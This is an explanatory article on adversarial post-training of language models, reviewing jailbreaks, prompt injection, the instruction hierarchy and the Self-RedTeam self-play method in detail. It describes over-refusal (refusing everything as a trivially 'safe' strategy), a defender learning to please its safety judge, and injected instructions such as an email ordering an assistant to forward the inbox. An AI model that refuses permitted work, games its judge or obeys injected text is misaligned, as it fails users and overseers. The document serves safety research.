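# Training language models against machine-generated attacks after pretraining

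## What it means to train a language model against attacks after pretraining

The first and largest stage of training a large language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. All later training is called post-training. Adversarial training is a part of post-training in which developers train the model on inputs chosen to make it fail, and reward it when it doesn't. At first people wrote most of these inputs by hand, but now another language model, or the model being trained, often writes them.

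### What the training stages leave open

A pretrained model has a broad command of language but no settled way of behaving, and it will continue whatever text it is given. Developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) next, collecting prompts with good, fully written answers and training the model to reproduce the answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no written answers. The model produces its own outputs, a grader scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. To train against an attack with RL, a developer therefore needs only a hostile prompt and a way to check the response, and a machine can supply both. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of attack generation at the scale of a production training run, makes the same distinction, describing SFT as teaching a prior over desirable behaviour and RL as starting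 from malicious prompts and reinforcing the safe responses.

A trained model can behave well on nearly every ordinary prompt and still fail on one that an attacker chooses. An ordinary test measures average behaviour over a collected set of prompts, but an attacker can choose any prompt outside that set. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this point about image classifiers, comparing them to a Potemkin village because they are convincing on naturally occurring data but prove to be a sham on inputs that rarely occur.

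*Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two causes for the success of attacks on language models. The first is competing objectives, since developers train the model to be both helpful and safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a request in a form that safety training didn't cover. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model may refuse an elaborate, machine-optimised attack but comply when the same request is in the past tense or another language. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) pursues a related hypothesis, that attack techniques a model resists individually can still work in combination.

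### Jailbreaks, injections and the instruction hierarchy

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer has trained it to refuse. Prompt injection uses text to make a model follow instructions that its developer or user did not authorise, though the instructions may be harmless in themselves. In direct injection, the text comes through the chat, as when a customer of a translation service tries to use it for something else. In indirect injection, the text is in a web page, a file or the output of a tool, and the user is the victim rather than the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) was an early demonstration of indirect injection, on systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

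In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe an email assistant that opens a message, finds an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and obeys. They attribute such failures to models often giving a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. To fix this, they propose ranking system and developer instructions above the user's, and the user's above text from tools.

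A model that ranks instructions by their source should still follow some of the lower-ranked ones. Wallace and colleagues (2024) separate lower-level instructions into aligned and misaligned ones. If a developer sets up a bot to sell cars, a customer's request to speak Spanish is aligned, and the bot should follow it, while an attempt to turn the bot into a gardening assistant is misaligned. They train the model to answer as though it had never seen the misaligned instructions. For simplicity, they treat every instruction in web pages and tool outputs as misaligned, although their own definition allows for harmless ones there, such as an invitation to click through to a sports score.

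They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, and its robustness to jailbreaks rose by over 30% even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also began to ignore or refuse some benign requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) later extended the ranking to five levels and made the training loss depend on how severe a violation is.

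A persistent drawback of this kind of training is over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe against jailbreaks. Over-refusal is also easy to miss. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) re-examined R2D2, an earlier adversarial training method that had been tested for safety in the normal chat format but for usefulness without it. When both tests used the chat format, the R2D2 model often refused benign questions.

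### The min-max objective

The formal statement of adversarial training comes from work on images. A classifier that labels a photograph correctly may label it wrongly after a change too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow and colleagues found a way to produce such changes with little computation. They compute how the classifier's loss *J* depends on each pixel, then move every pixel a small step ε in the direction that raises the loss.

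$$x_{\text{attacked}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the images attacked in this way. Training that gave equal weight to clean images and freshly attacked ones lowered that error rate to 17.9%. Networks trained instead on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked images, depending on the type of noise. The useful training inputs were those that targeted the network's current weaknesses, and the researchers described the procedure as learning to play an adversarial game.

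Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the game down as a single problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y} \Big[ \, \max_{\delta \in S} \; J(\theta, \, x+\delta, \, y) \Big]$$

Here *J* is again the loss and 𝔼 an average over labelled images; θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label, and *S* for the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, the permitted change that does the most damage. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for weights that keep even that damage small. With a reward in place of a loss the signs swap, and the problem for a language model becomes

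$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, a)} \, R(x, y)\right]$$

where *x* is now a task, *a* an attack from the permitted set *A(x)*, *y* the response of the defender π with weights θ, and *R* the judge's score. In words: the defender maximises its expected reward under the attacks that minimise it.

For images, this formulation came close to a guarantee, because no permitted change can fool a network whose worst-case loss is small. Mądry and colleagues found that a simple repeated-step attack reached about the same loss from many random starting points, which suggested that it was finding nearly the worst case. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

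The worst-case attack is harder to find in text than in images. A pixel's value can change by a tiny amount, so the gradient shows how to adjust it to strengthen the attack, whereas a token can only be swapped for another token. The number of possible attack strings also grows exponentially with their length. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a well-known method that searches for a string of tokens to append to a prompt, needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for a single attack, according to Xhonneux and colleagues. The training method R2D2 runs this search inside its training loop. Xhonneux and colleagues instead perturb the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model). Their training took 299 times less compute than R2D2, and the resulting models still resisted attacks in real text. The drawback is that a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any text a user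 could send.

The second problem is with the average over *x*. Training can only use the prompts in its dataset, and Hu and colleagues argue that these are far too sparse a sample of open-ended language. A developer can solve the inner problem well around each training prompt without ever coming close to its past-tense version. They say this is why adversarially trained models still fail on plain rewordings.

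Developers can get around the search problem by training a language model with RL to generate attacks. RL needs only a score for each attack, not a gradient through the text, and the trained attacker can produce a new attack in a few generations instead of a fresh search. But the developer loses the guarantee that the defender is trained against the worst possible attack. The inner minimum becomes the worst attack this attacker produces, so the attacker's strength limits the defender's robustness.

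### One training step, worked through

Suppose an agent has to summarise an email about a change of meeting room. The attacker may add only one sentence to the email, and its goal, fixed in advance, is to make the summary end with a remark about penguins. The attacker writes four versions of the sentence, and the agent (the defender) processes each version of the email once, giving four rollouts. For each rollout, a judge checks whether the remark appears and whether the summary is correct. The attacker gets a reward of 1 if the remark appears, and the defender gets 1 if the remark is absent and the summary is correct.

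A common way to turn such scores into an update is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, apply to both sides. It compares each reward with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where *r̄* is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. The result, the advantage, sets how strongly and in which direction the update pushes the tokens of that rollout.

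| What the defender does | Attacker's reward | Attacker's advantage | Defender's reward | Defender's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises, then mentions penguins | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1 |
| Summarises correctly | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| Summarises correctly | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| Declines to summarise the email | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

The attacker's update makes the first wording more likely and the other three less likely. The defender's update makes the two clean summaries more likely and both the penguins and the refusal less likely. The refusal defeats the attack, so a judge that looked only for penguins would have rewarded it.

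Real systems add to this basic setup. Bullwinkel and colleagues alternate between training the attacker and training the defender, holding the other fixed each time. They also mix in benign prompts, on which the defender gets a separate score for helpfulness. In the loop that Wallace and colleagues (2026) describe, an invalid attack gets no reward. An attack would be invalid, for example, if the attacker rewrote the room number in the email instead of adding its one sentence. If all four rollouts had received the same reward, because the attacker always failed or always succeeded, every advantage would have been zero and neither model would have learned anything.

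### Where the attacks come from

The simplest source of attacks is a fixed dataset, written by people or collected from earlier methods. Such a dataset is easy to reuse and inspect, but it does not change as the defender does. Wallace and colleagues (2026) say that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in these datasets and remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which are developed against the finished defence.

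A second source of attacks is a prompted model, an existing language model that the developer asks to write attacks without changing its weights. The field's early work used this method. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one copy of DeepMind's Gopher model to write questions for a chatbot built on another copy, and a classifier to flag offensive replies. Half a million questions, generated from a one-line prompt, drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested several uncensored models, whose refusals had been removed, and found that they were not automatically good attackers.

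The third option is to train the attacker against a frozen defender, so that it learns which attacks work on that particular model. Perez and colleagues did this too, using RL, and their best attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time. Because the defender stays frozen, a developer who wants a more robust model has to collect the attacks, retrain the defender on them, and repeat the process.

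Finally, attacker and defender can train together, so that each keeps facing a recent version of the other. They may be separate models, or a single set of weights may play both parts, as in Self-RedTeam. Bullwinkel and colleagues write the defender's side of the game as

$$\max_{\theta_D} \; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{adv}}}[1 - \mathcal{A}] + \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{benign}}}[\mathcal{H}]$$

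Here *o* is an objective, harmful or benign, 𝒜 measures how far the attack achieved its aim, and ℋ measures helpfulness on benign requests. The attacker maximises the same 𝒜, with some extra terms for the quality of its prompts. In principle this comes closest to the min-max problem, because the attacks keep adapting to the defender's current weaknesses, but that depends on the attacker continuing to look for new ones.

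### Why trained attackers repeat one trick

An attacker trained to find successful attacks often doesn't produce varied ones. Of the questions from the most successful attacker that Perez and colleagues trained, 78% contained the word "invisible", because asking what the target would do if it were invisible tended to draw bad replies. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) reports that its attacker collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts when the reward for variety was removed.

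The cause is mostly the reward. If only success counts, the attacker does best by using its single most reliable attack every time. To change this incentive, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), first had a model generate a long list of different goals, each with its own automatic yes-or-no grader. They then trained an attacker that made several attempts in a row and earned extra reward for attacks that differed from its previous ones in style or tactics. The resulting attacks were considerably more varied and still worked. However, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a diversity bonus sometimes improved both variety and success on unfamiliar goals, but at other times made training so unstable that the run collapsed.

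Two small experiments from 2026 put numbers on the narrowing. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, co-trained an attacker with 14 billion parameters and a smaller defender, and measured how far apart the attacks on any one behaviour lay in an embedding space. Attack diversity retention is that average distance, summed over behaviours *b*, as a share of its value before training:

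$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

After 24 attacker updates, the three runs were at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while attack success had risen. The follow-up paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), investigated the cause. In the co-trained run, between 83% and 88% of the late attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest, so a ten-point advantage was enough for one opening to displace most others.

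The follow-up gives only partial support to the idea that training the defender alongside the attacker keeps the attacks diverse, because the defender should learn to resist whichever attack is used most. After 12 iterations, the attacker facing a frozen defender retained 50% of its original diversity, compared with 89% for the co-trained attacker, but by iteration 24 the figures were 52% and 55%. Each setup was run only once, and the two runs already differed before the first defender update, so some of the early gap may be due to chance. Each defender update was also only about twelve optimiser steps, so heavier defender training might work better. If it does not, a co-trained defender spends much of its training on one kind of attack and may learn little about the others.

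### Three meanings of stable behaviour

Developers hope that adversarial training will make a model's behaviour stable, which can mean at least three things. The first is resistance to hostile input, meaning that the model does what it should even when someone has written all or part of the prompt to make the model do otherwise. The min-max objective describes this property, and attack success rates measure it.

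Stability can also mean that a model's trained behaviour survives further training. The objective does not train for this, because its attacker changes only the input, not the weights. A model that resists such attacks may therefore still lose its trained behaviour easily when it is trained further. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single harmful prompt and a small number of GRPO steps removed the safety training from a wide range of models. GRPO can also build up safety behaviour if whoever runs the training chooses a reward that favours it.

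The third property is good behaviour when nobody is attacking. Image classifiers gain this property from training against attacks, because the permitted changes to an image include no change at all, so a network that handles the worst case also classifies the clean image correctly. A language model trained only on hostile prompts has no such guarantee and can become useless on benign ones, so benign prompts have to be added to the training separately. It can also misbehave in ordinary use, in ways that no attacker had a reason to provoke. Perez and colleagues, for example, found offensive replies to innocent questions.

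## Self-RedTeam: one model trained as both attacker and defender

Self-RedTeam is a co-training method in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. The model writes attacks under one set of instructions and answers them under another, and every update changes the weights that both roles share. The method first appeared in June 2025, and its developers revised their account of it in July 2026 for ICML, a machine learning conference. They say they shared the weights because a second model would roughly double the memory needed for training, and because they wanted to see whether a model could find and correct its own blind spots without adapting to an outside attacker's habits.

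In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025), one of the developers, blamed the weakness of current safety training on the division of work between two teams. One team attacks a finished model, and the other then trains the model on the resulting dataset of attacks. She argued that this process keeps finding the same few exploits, whereas an attacker facing a constantly learning defender should eventually cover the whole space of attacks.

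### One round of the game

A round begins with a plainly worded seed prompt from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests. Half the seeds are harmful and half are harmless. The attacker must rewrite a harmful seed so that it is more likely to get a harmful answer, and a harmless seed so that it looks like a jailbreak but still asks for nothing harmful. The attacker writes out its reasoning first, then the new prompt. The defender sees only the new prompt and writes its own private reasoning before replying.

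In one published round, the seed was about exploiting people in need. The attacker proposed a more specific setting in its reasoning, then rewrote the prompt to request help with a particular kind of fraud. The defender noted in its reasoning that the scheme looked like a scam, and replied with advice for potential victims on how to recognise one.

WildGuard, a separate safety classifier with 7 billion parameters, labels each round for whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The attacker rewrites only half of the seeds. The defender gets the rest unchanged, so it also trains on plain requests.

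### The rewards, and why half the seeds are harmless

Leaving out the weights on the individual terms, the two roles' rewards are

$$R_D = R_{\text{harm}} + R_{\text{refusal}} + R_{D,\text{format}}$$

$$R_A = -\,(R_{\text{harm}} + R_{\text{refusal}}) + R_{A,\text{format}} + R_{\text{revision}}$$

The first term is positive when the defender's reply is harmless and negative when it is harmful. The refusal term is positive when the defender refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and negative otherwise. Both roles get a format reward for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer. Only the attacker gets the revision term, which rewards a rewrite that stays faithful to its seed.

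If every seed were harmful, a defender could earn the full reward in every round by refusing everything. Harmless seeds penalize that strategy. They also give the attacker a second way to win, which is to rewrite a harmless question to look harmful so that the defender refuses it. Safety-trained models tend to over-refuse such questions, so the attacker also produces training data for that problem.

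The revision term keeps the attacker on topic. Without it, faithfulness to the seeds dropped markedly in a run that trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender. But a rewritten harmful prompt counts as faithful only if WildGuard still labels it harmful, so an attack disguised well enough to fool WildGuard earns a lower reward than a cruder one. The defender may therefore get little practice against the kind of disguise a real attacker would want.

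### Updating one set of weights for two roles

After a batch of rounds, the developers turn the rewards into advantages with REINFORCE++, an RL algorithm that compares each reward with the rest of the batch. It needs only one rollout per prompt, whereas GRPO compares several attempts at the same prompt. The developers normalise rewards using a separate mean and standard deviation for each role, and report that this was particularly important for good performance.

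Normalising rewards separately for each role would give more weight to the rare rounds from which both roles have most to learn. Suppose the winner of a round gets +1 and the loser −1, and the attacker wins one of ten rounds. Pooled together, the rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the successful attack gets an advantage of +1, the same as each of the nine successful defences. With separate normalisation, the attacker's rewards have a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The successful attack then gets +3 and each failed one −0.33, while the defender gets −3 for its one loss and +0.33 for each win.

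RL on this game alone damaged ordinary instruction-following. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a stronger reference model, the win rate of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. The developers therefore added supervised examples to every update. Each example contains a harmless prompt, the original model's answer, and reasoning that the same model wrote afterwards to fit the answer. The win rate recovered to 38.1%, but the share of adversarial WildJailbreak prompts that succeeded as attacks rose from 27.2% to 37.2%. In the reported results, "Self-RedTeam" refers to the version with supervised data.

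### The safety theorem

The developers back the method with a theorem about an idealised version of the game. A reward *r* scores each prompt and reply between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores zero or more. The expected score *V* is the average of *r* when the attacker draws its prompts from a strategy πₐ and the defender draws its replies from a strategy π_D. The defender tries to raise *V* and the attacker tries to lower it:

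$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D} V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, here π*ₐ for the attacker and π*_D for the defender, where neither side can gain by changing only its own. According to Theorem 1, at any such equilibrium the defender replies safely to every possible prompt.

The argument is short. The defender can always refuse, and a refusal never scores below zero. So the score at equilibrium must be at least zero, or the defender would do better by refusing everything. Now suppose that some prompt *y*₀ still drew an unsafe reply. The attacker could send *y*₀ every time and push the score down to −1, which contradicts the assumption that it had nothing to gain by changing strategy. Writing π⁰ₐ for the attacker that always sends *y*₀, and π_ref for the defender that always refuses,

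$$V(\pi_A^0,\pi_D^*) \;\ge\; V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*) \;\ge\; V(\pi_A^*,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; 0$$

The same would hold in any two-player game of this form in which one side always has a safe move, whether or not the players are language models.

A language model samples its replies, so the inequality applies to the average score on each prompt. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), who train a separate attacker and defender in *MAGIC*, a later method, point out that the theorem therefore guarantees safety only in expectation. Suppose that a helpful, safe reply to some prompt scores +1, an unsafe reply scores −1, and the defender replies unsafely 30% of the time. The average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so an attacker that can hold the score at zero with other prompts has no reason to send this one, and the flaw can survive at equilibrium. This can't happen on a prompt where refusal is the best safe reply,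 since any chance of an unsafe reply takes the average below zero. Wen and colleagues use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must reply as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends, but they concede that computing it exactly is generally intractable for language models.

A defender can also be safe but useless at equilibrium. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) shows that if the attacker sends only prompts to which no safe reply scores above zero, then refusing everything is a best response, and the attacker can't push the score any lower. This pair of strategies is an equilibrium, as is the pair with an ideal defender that refuses harmful requests and helps with the rest, and the theorem covers both without distinguishing between them.

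### How far the theorem applies to the real training

The attacker doesn't choose its seeds, and half of them are harmless, which in practice resolves much of this objection. But the harmless seeds also invalidate a step of the proof. The proof assumes that a refusal never scores below zero, but the real reward for refusing a harmless prompt is negative.

The developers answer the general worry about extra reward terms in an appendix. They treat the extra requirements as limits on which attackers and defenders may enter the game. Both must keep to the format, the attacker must be able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless ones. The game is still zero-sum within those limits, and they conclude that the theorem applies unchanged. This seems too quick, because the proof can no longer use a defender that refuses everything. Fixing it requires assuming that some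 permitted defender answers every harmless prompt and is safe on all the others. That assumption is plausible, but it is much stronger than assuming that a defender can refuse.

Training can't enforce such limits exactly, so the developers replace them with penalties of strength λ, where Reg measures how badly a role breaks its rules:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\; \mathbb{E}[r] + \lambda\,\text{Reg}(\pi_A), \qquad \max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\text{Reg}(\pi_D)$$

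As λ goes to infinity, the penalised game becomes the constrained one, and for a large finite λ the paper cites standard results that bound the error. Those results apply to solutions of the penalised game, but 200 training steps may not come near a solution, and the paper says that the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence.

One could measure the distance by how much either side could still gain by switching strategy, which game theorists call exploitability. An earlier red-teaming method, in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023), combines a population of attackers and defenders and is designed to reduce exploitability step by step. The evidence for Self-RedTeam is weaker. Its defender's replies were harmless in nearly 100% of late training rounds, but those rounds were against its own attacker, which may not be strong.

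At the equilibrium in Theorem 1, no prompt draws an unsafe reply. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model still gave unsafe replies to 37.2% of the adversarial WildJailbreak prompts, as scored by WildGuard, which was also the judge during training. So the model wasn't at that equilibrium, and the case for Self-RedTeam has to rest on its measured results.

### Results on five models

The developers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The second Llama was "abliterated", meaning its tendency to refuse had been removed. The table gives each figure before and after training.

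| Model | Adversarial WildJailbreak prompts that succeed | Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 24.7% → 21.4% |
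| Llama 3.1-8B, abliterated | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 19.7% → 16.3% |

The seeds came from a different part of the same collection as this test, but Qwen2.5-14B's gains did not shrink on prompts from elsewhere. On HarmBench's adversarial prompts, which come from a range of other attack methods, attack success fell from 13.1% to 6.4%.

The developers also tested three attacks that adapt to the target model. In PAIR, another language model keeps refining a prompt in response to the target's replies. Its success rate against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 21.8% before training to 10.8% after. The rate for AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts by mutation and selection, fell from 17.0% to 10.5%. The rate for X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. The X-Teaming test used 50 harmful behaviours. If the rate counts behaviours, as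 the round figures suggest, the attack succeeded on 38 before training and 33 after, a difference that could easily be noise. A small effect wouldn't be surprising anyway, since the training game has only one prompt and one reply.

The headline claim for Self-RedTeam is a safety improvement of "up to 95%", and Jaques closed her talk by calling the procedure 95% safer than standard training. The figure seems to come from a single result, the fall in Llama's harmful replies from 6.3% to 0.3% on plain harmful requests from the WildGuard test set. The average relative gain over nine safety measures was 33.4%, 39.5% and 44.7% for the three Qwen models and 45.2% for the ordinary Llama. The absolute rates in the table are a better guide than these averages, which can give a lot of weight to small changes. For Qwen2.5-14B, a drop from 2.2% to zero on easy requests counts as a 100% improvement, twice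 as much as halving the success rate of the adversarial prompts.

### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

To find out what self-play adds, the developers also trained defenders alone, on a fixed set of prompts, with and without the supervised data. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B:

| Training | Adversarial WildJailbreak success | Adversarial HarmBench success | Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
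|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Defender only, supervised data | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play, supervised data (Self-RedTeam) | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Self-play, no private reasoning | 30.8% | 3.1% | 94.8% | 37.7% |

Self-play beats defender-only training on both attack tests, but the resulting model refuses slightly more harmless prompts. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that another self-play method significantly outperformed baselines trained on static adversarial datasets.

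Self-play's advantage is less consistent across the other models. With supervised data on both sides, self-play left fewer successful WildJailbreak attacks on all five models. But on HarmBench's adversarial prompts, it led to slightly higher attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B (16.1% against 15.9%) and the ordinary Llama (14.4% against 13.7%). It also did worse, by at most a percentage point, on all four safety-trained models on DAN, a set of jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. Without the supervised data, self-play did better on all three tests for every Qwen model. The supervised examples seem to undo part of what the defender learned from the attacker.

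The paper describes defender-only training as training against static attacks, but the RL dataset it describes contains only WildJailbreak's plain prompts, with the jailbreaks kept for testing. The defender-only models therefore appear to have trained on plain harmful requests and never on disguised ones. If so, the comparison shows only that training on rewritten attacks beats training on plain requests, which is unsurprising. A natural test of whether the attacker has to keep learning would be to train a defender on rewrites from a frozen copy of the attacker. Self-play also gave the defender 50% more training samples, which the comparison doesn't correct for.

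### How varied the attacks were

The developers' explanation for the gains is that self-play keeps the attacks varied. To check this, they had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each method into 35 known tactics. When the attacker trained alone against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story. Under self-play the most common tactic accounted for 29.8%. One can turn such a distribution into an effective number of tactics by way of its entropy, where *pᵢ* is the share of attacks that use tactic *i*:

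$$N_{\text{eff}} = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

This gives 4.6 tactics for self-play and 1.9 for the lone attacker.

The gain is much smaller relative to the untrained attacker. Diversity by sentence embeddings rose from 0.832 to 0.866, or about 4%, so self-play mostly prevented a collapse in diversity. Even this result seems at odds with Tava's experiments, in which a co-trained attacker lost over a third of its diversity, but the two measured diversity differently. Tava compared attacks on the same behaviour, while Self-RedTeam compared attacks from many different seeds, which add some variety even if the attacker uses only a few tricks.

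The developers also report that the new attacks were much less predictable to the base model than its own attacks, with a perplexity of 24.7 compared with 8.6. They take this as evidence that the new attacks are novel, but garbled text would also raise perplexity.

The variant without private reasoning is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Its attacks were the least diverse of all, yet its Qwen defenders were more robust to adversarial WildJailbreak prompts than those of the finished Self-RedTeam at every size. For the 3-billion-parameter model, attacks succeeded 31.6% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the finished Self-RedTeam. Varied attacks may still help, but these results don't show that variety made the defenders robust.

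### Refusals and lost abilities

Private reasoning does help on Llama. Without it, the ordinary Llama answered only 52.8% of the harmless prompts that look suspicious, and the abliterated one 47.0%, so both had moved far towards refusing everything. With reasoning and supervised data, they answered 93.6% and 80.6%. Jaques put the increase in refusals at only 5%, which fits the ordinary Llama, but the abliterated model went from refusing almost none of these prompts to refusing about one in five.

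Llama also became worse at following instructions. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell by 13.5% in relative terms, and the abliterated version's fell by 17.1%. The Qwen models held steady or improved on that test, and the developers base their claim of minimal capability loss on this result. But every model with reported results got worse on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers obey explicit requirements, such as a word limit. Qwen2.5-14B met all the requirements on 74.3% of prompts, down from 80.4%, and Qwen2.5-3B did so on 54.9%, down from 63.4%. Scores on tests of general knowledge barely changed.

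The developers compared Self-RedTeam with two methods that work on a model's internal activations. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations during training and trains the model to behave well despite the changes. Circuit breakers train the model to disrupt its own activations when they start to lead to harmful output. On Qwen2.5-7B, latent adversarial training cut the success rate of adversarial WildJailbreak prompts to 22.8%, compared with 48.4% for Self-RedTeam, but the model then answered only 55.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. On Llama, it answered only 0.4% of the XSTest questions but 82.4% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. This gap suggests that the run may have been badly configured, and the developers say the method is sensitive to details such as which layers it targets.

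Circuit breakers barely helped Qwen but were competitive with Self-RedTeam on Llama. There, Self-RedTeam did better on WildJailbreak (19.2% against 31.2%), while circuit breakers did better on adversarial HarmBench prompts (10.5% against 13.8%) and DAN (5.0% against 21.3%) and preserved Llama's ability to follow instructions.

### Did the model only learn to please its judge?

WildGuard supplies the reward during training and also scores several of the tests afterwards. A defender could therefore look safer just by learning what WildGuard misses. The developers offer three replies to this concern.

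The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and tested the result with WildGuard. The new model did better than the one trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 measures, and adversarial WildJailbreak prompts succeeded against it 44.1% of the time instead of 48.9%. This rules out quirks peculiar to WildGuard as the source of the earlier gains, because a model trained without WildGuard should then have done worse. The two safety classifiers may well share some blind spots, though.

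The adaptive attacks provide the best evidence because other models judged whether they succeeded. A HarmBench classifier judged PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o judged X-Teaming. PAIR's success rate still halved on the 14-billion-parameter model.

Self-RedTeam improved scores on the four benchmarks that use fixed labels instead of a judge, including XSTest and DAN, except that Llama slipped from 97.1% to 95.8% on StrongREJECT. But a fixed label only specifies whether the model should refuse a prompt. In the developers' safety tests, a classifier still decides whether each reply is a refusal, after cutting the reply to 512 tokens.

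Together, the replies make it unlikely that the gains are mainly an artifact of the judge. They don't show that the judge's standard of safety is right, and that standard is the only one the defender can learn. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds the evaluator to the training loop as a third role alongside the attacker and defender.

### What sharing the weights costs

With two separate models, training the defender leaves the attacker's weights alone. In Self-RedTeam it moves them too. La Malfa and colleagues write the side effect of a small defender step, of size η, on the attacker's objective *J*ₐ as

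$$J_A(\theta + \eta\nabla J_D) \approx J_A(\theta) + \eta\,\langle \nabla J_A, \nabla J_D\rangle$$

where *J*_D is the defender's objective. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, every improvement in the defender directly weakens the attacker. They argue that the model then settles into a compromise in which neither role is strong and the defender no longer faces real pressure.

Llama's results offer some support for this. During self-play, its attacker refused to write the attack in 25.3% of sampled cases, while no Qwen attacker refused more than 0.11% of the time. Self-RedTeam's developers accept that Llama's safety training can leak into the attacker through the shared weights, but they attribute the refusals to Llama's general readiness to refuse. Wen and colleagues had the same problem with an attacker that had its own weights, and had to fine-tune it on example attacks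 before RL could start, so sharing weights can't be the whole cause.

To test their argument, La Malfa and colleagues froze the base model and gave each role its own small set of trainable weights (a LoRA adapter). They then sent attacks on 100 harmful requests to the untrained model. The separate attackers succeeded 35% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 24% at 7 billion, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. Part of the gap at the smaller size arose because Self-RedTeam's attacker often wrote remarks about how to improve a prompt instead of writing the prompt.

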